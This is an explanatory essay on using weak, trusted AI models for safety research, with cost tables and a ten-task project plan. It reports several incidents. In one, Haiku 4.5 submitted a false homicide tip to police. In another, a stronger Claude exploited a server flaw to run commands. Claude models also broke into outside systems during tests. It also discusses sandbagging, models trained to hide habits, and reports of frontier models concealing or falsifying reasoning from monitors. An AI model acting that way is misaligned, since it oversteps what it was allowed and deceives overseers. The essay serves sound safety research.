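In July 2026 Anthropic had Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a form for sending tips to the police. The model submitted the form, writing that it might have information and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area, although the website contained no description of the killer.

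Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's account of its instructions, which barred the model from logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, ten weeks after the model sent it. By then the police website had marked it as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to investigators, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

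Anthropic thinks Haiku was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. If so, the model was unreliable but not scheming. It seems to have treated a gap in its instructions as permission. Haiku made this mistake even though its system card had reported a year earlier that it compared favorably with larger Claude models on many measures of alignment. A team that gives work to such a model has to foresee gaps like this one, which takes judgment, or keep the model away from anything it could damage.

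Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which disclosed the tip, also describes cases involving much stronger models. Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a tool it needed on a university's server, so it found a flaw in a script there and used it to run its own commands. Anthropic calls most of the cases "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. The police tip doesn't fit that description well, because no restriction blocked Haiku. These cases are too few to show which models misbehave more often. But a simple block on outside connections would have stopped Haiku's mistake, and it might not stop a model that can find flaws in servers.

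### Small models as experimental subjects

Greenblatt (2025), in *AIs at the current capability level may be important*, points out that weak models may still be in use when dangerous ones exist. Greenblatt still mostly agrees with people who argue that safety research on today's models is much less valuable than later research will be, because the dangerous models will be very different.

Developers may not manage to build trusted models much more capable than those of mid-2025, when Greenblatt was writing, however powerful the leading models become. He predicted that trusted models would become a lot more capable, but thought it plausible that they wouldn't, especially if AI advanced quickly.

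Some experiments need a subject that isn't scheming. For instance, researchers can test a detector for hidden misbehavior by training a fault into one copy of a model and leaving another copy alone. A good detector should flag only the first. But if the original model was already scheming, a detector that correctly flagged both copies would appear to have raised a false alarm on the second.

Researchers could also look for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. They could measure how ability grows with size across several trusted models and check whether a larger model falls suspiciously far below the trend. This check only works if the smaller models aren't sandbagging too.

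Greenblatt's other reason is computing power. When he wrote, a shortage of researchers limited most safety work. As AI systems take over the researchers' work, he expects computing power for experiments to become scarcer relative to labor, so safety researchers will want to run as many experiments as they can on small models.

### One experiment at two prices

Greenblatt illustrates the saving with an experiment that takes an AI researcher 1,000 runs to plan and 1,000,000 runs of a large model to carry out. A run is one forward pass, in which the model processes its input once. The AI researcher could instead spend 10,000 runs finding an equally valuable version that works on a model 100 times cheaper. In the table, one unit of cost is one run of the large model.

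| | Test on the large model | Test on the small model |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, by the large model | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Test: 1,000,000 runs | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 1,001,000 | 20,000 |

The original experiment uses about fifty times as many resources as the small version. Planning the small version could take up to 991,000 runs before the two used the same amount. But this saving depends on the test needing many runs. If the test took only 1,000, the original would use 2,000 units and the small version 10,010, nearly all of it for planning. The method therefore suits only experiments that involve a lot of training.

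Greenblatt acknowledges that real trade-offs won't be this simple, because extra planning can't recover everything researchers would have learned from a larger experiment. How much it recovers varies, as Anthropic found when it got mixed results from trying its agents' methods on larger models. Greenblatt suggests favoring techniques that researchers have a principled reason to expect will work on stronger models.

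In this example the small model is only being studied, and the large model still does all the planning, so the example can't show that a weak model would make a good researcher.

### Small models as research workers

The best evidence is on labeling. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) compared labels from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with labels from paid master's students on whether answers to math problems were correct. The two agreed on 91–95% of answers, depending on the set of problems. The students had a reference answer to compare against, so the task was close to ideally routine, yet the paper still recommends caution about relying on the model's labels.

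Agreement is lower when labels depend on interpretation. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined how chatbots respond when users disagree with them. GPT-5.4-mini matched 82% of 320 human labels. It was best at noticing apologies and worst at judging what had happened to the chatbot's original claim, and the human labelers also agreed least on that judgment. Some of the disagreement comes from the question rather than the labeler. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that each pair of AI models it tested gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of examples.

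Whether 95% accuracy is good enough depends on what the labels are for. Imagine 1,000 chatbot answers, of which 50 contain a lie, and a weak model that judges 95% of both honest and dishonest answers correctly. It flags about 95 answers, half of them wrongly. A person can remove the false alarms by reading those 95, which takes about a tenth of the time needed to read all 1,000. But two or three lies remain among the 905 unflagged answers, and a random check of 100 of those has only about a one in four chance of finding any. Missing two or three lies hardly affects an estimate of how often the chatbot lies, but it could be disastrous if the purpose was to find the one dangerous answer.

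In 2026, Anthropic searched its records for tests in which Claude had broken into outside systems. It relied on an AI agent's search to save time, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The agent missed some records of tests with internet access, including a fourth break-in, and staff found them only while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then ran a first scan over about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that it flagged. This review found no further cases as serious. The episode is evidence about giving this kind of sorting to AI in general, not to small models in particular.

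*From LLM-anation to LLM-orchestrator* (2025) proposes letting small models label the easy items and pass the rest to a large model. In its tests, small models trained for the subject were better than large general ones at judging whether a text was positive or negative. This arrangement is less reassuring in safety research, because the large model would get the difficult items, where a scheming model could most easily give a wrong answer unnoticed. A person might have to check some of those.

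### Looking for hidden habits

Investigation is much harder than labeling. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden habits, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. They also trained the models not to confess. Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model by questioning it and making ten guesses about its habit. It succeeded if any guess was right.

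Haiku succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best extra tool. That tool had another model write varied opening texts for the suspect model to continue, then gave Haiku all the results at once. When Haiku had to write the opening texts itself, it did no better than with chat alone, and in two thirds of the attempts it never tried to write any. Part of the weak model's apparent success therefore came from people who had designed a tool to make up for its weaknesses.

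Haiku also had trouble turning evidence into a hypothesis. Some models had learned to fake solutions to impossible programming problems. A tool that reads a model's internals correctly pointed to the format of programming problems, but Haiku kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that it is easy to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis but hard to come up with the right one. They didn't test a stronger investigator, so we can't tell from the study how much better one would have done.

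The same experiments give some evidence on whether descriptions of a model's internals help a weak investigator. On one version of a model with a habit of skepticism about laws regulating AI, Haiku found the habit in 1 of 16 attempts by chat, and in 14 of 16 with a tool that describes internal activity in words. But across all the habits, tools that read internals clearly helped only with the models easiest to investigate. With models that had stronger training against confessing, these tools lowered the success rate by three or four percentage points. The results don't measure how well Haiku could write such descriptions.

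There is less direct evidence for giving replication to weaker models. A weak model may be a reasonable choice when the original code is available, because anyone can compare the new result with the old one. Failures are harder to interpret. Suppose that 80 of 100 published results are correct and that a weak model makes a mistake in 30% of its replications. If the wrong results never replicate, 20 attempts fail because the original was wrong and 24 because the model made a mistake, so fewer than half of the failures point to a real problem. If a worker makes mistakes in only 5% of replications, 20 attempts still fail because the original was wrong, but only 4 fail because of a mistake. A team using the weak model can probably accept its successes but needs someone to repeat its failures.

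### One project in ten tasks

In a hypothetical project, a team tests a detector that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether the model is hiding something. The team plants a fault in one copy of a model, keeps another copy clean, and checks whether the detector can tell them apart. The table divides this project into ten tasks. Its ratings and assignments are the author's own analysis, not measurements.

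| Task | How well specified | Cost of checking | Harm of an unnoticed error | Ability required | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a fault that resembles a real danger | Poorly | High | High | High | Person |
| 2. Decide whether the clean copy really is clean | Poorly | High | High | High | Person |
| 3. Write thousands of examples of the fault | Well | Low | Medium | Low | Weak model |
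| 4. Train one copy to have the fault and hide it | Well | Medium | Medium | High | Strong model with checks |
| 5. Grade how often the fault appears | Well | Low | Medium | Low | Weak model |
| 6. Look for accidental clues that give the fault away | Partly | Medium | High | High | Strong model with checks |
| 7. Write the code that compares the two copies | Mostly | Medium | High | High | Strong model with checks |
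| 8. Run the detector and record its scores | Well | Low | High | Low | Weak model |
| 9. Repeat the experiment from new random starting points | Well | Low | Low | Low | Weak model |
| 10. Decide what the result implies about real models | Poorly | High | High | High | Person |

A weak model can do a task if the instructions can be complete, a person can easily check the result, and the work is within the model's ability. If the work is too hard for a weak model but someone can still check the result, a strong model does it. The remaining tasks are fuzzy. People make mistakes on them too, but nobody yet has a good way to check an AI's answers.

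Recording the scores (task 8) is simple enough for either model. The weak one is the better choice because a scheming model might try to make the detector fail, which it could easily do by changing a few numbers. A person can also check a handful of the scores by rerunning them with little effort.

Writing the examples (task 3) is a less certain choice for a weaker model. In one version of their training, Sheshadri and colleagues had a version of Claude Sonnet, not a small model, write 3,000 sample conversations for each habit. A weaker model might repeat the same phrases, and the detector could learn to spot those phrases instead of the fault. Somebody has to look for clues like this (task 6), and a strong model that reports none may be mistaken or dishonest. The team could plant a few clues and see whether the model finds them, although a scheming model might report those and omit others.

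The choice of fault (task 1) includes how to plant it, and AuditBench suggests that this can determine whether a detector finds it. Averaged over all its tools, Haiku found 51.3% of the habits in models that had learned them from written descriptions and had the milder training against confessing. It found 22.2% of the same habits in models that had learned them from sample conversations and had the stronger training. A team that tried only the easier kind could conclude that its detector worked well, and checking the code would not reveal the mistake.

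The clean copy (task 2) presents a circular problem, because the team would need a working detector to prove that the model isn't hiding anything. Greenblatt's solution is to choose a model that is too weak to scheme. A person still has to decide how weak the model must be.

Four of the ten tasks go to the weak model, but those four could easily take most of the running time. AuditBench tried 13 sets of tools on 56 models, 16 times each, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations. At that scale, the price of the model running them matters a great deal.

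### When the weaker model costs more

A weaker planner can waste more compute than it saves. In Greenblatt's small-model version, planning takes half of the 20,000 units, so a planner that used a hundredth of the compute would reduce the total to 10,100. But in Kanke's study, a small model's sound experiments were informative only about half as often as a larger model's. If the team has to plan and run everything twice, the total rises to 20,200, slightly more than the original. On the full-size test, the weaker planner would save almost nothing on planning and waste another million units. Weak models are therefore not worth using to design experiments unless the experiments take very little compute.

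Weaker models can also use up people's time. Suppose a team has 100 pieces of work to check at five minutes each, and each mistake takes half an hour to fix. Checking and fixing the batch takes a person about 18 hours if a weak model gets 20 pieces wrong, and about 11 if a strong model gets 5 wrong. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid safety researchers, the difference is about $1,100, which may be more than the team saved by using the cheaper model. As in the speedup formula, the hours people still have to work limit how fast the whole project can go.

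This comparison assumes that five minutes is enough to check a piece of work from either model. That may be true for honest mistakes, but deliberate sabotage would be harder to find. If checking the strong model's work takes ten minutes per piece, the person spends about 19 hours, and the strong model's advantage disappears. The value of a trusted model therefore depends largely on how much checking time it saves, which nobody has measured for safety research.

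Another objection is that safety research may fall behind if a company restricts its safety researchers to weak models while its own engineers and its rivals use the strongest ones to build better AI. Claude Opus 4.8 outperformed 28 safety researchers on problems with good tests, so a company that refused such help would give up a lot. This is a strong argument for using capable models on tasks like 4 and 7, where people can test the code, but a much weaker one for tasks that nobody can check, because doing them faster doesn't help if the answers are wrong.

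### Doubts about the strongest models

Some people who work with the most capable models share these worries. For the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be safely released, and that the models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some think this is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

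According to these sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning completely or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. If so, reading how a strong model reached its conclusions, one of the main ways to check its research, becomes less reliable. The sources are anonymous and the article gives no measurements, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens. The article is better evidence that many insiders are worried than that the best trusted models have stopped improving.

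These are also the models that could contribute most. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce solutions to hundreds of math problems. Computers can check a formal proof regardless of the motives of the model that wrote it, but they can't check an argument that a new AI system is safe in the same way.

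In response to Mills, OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. Employees are debating whether to use future frontier models only inside the companies, but Anthropic's spokesperson warned that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Automated safety research is one of the most likely internal uses, so a model withheld from customers could still write the tests used to decide whether its successor is safe.
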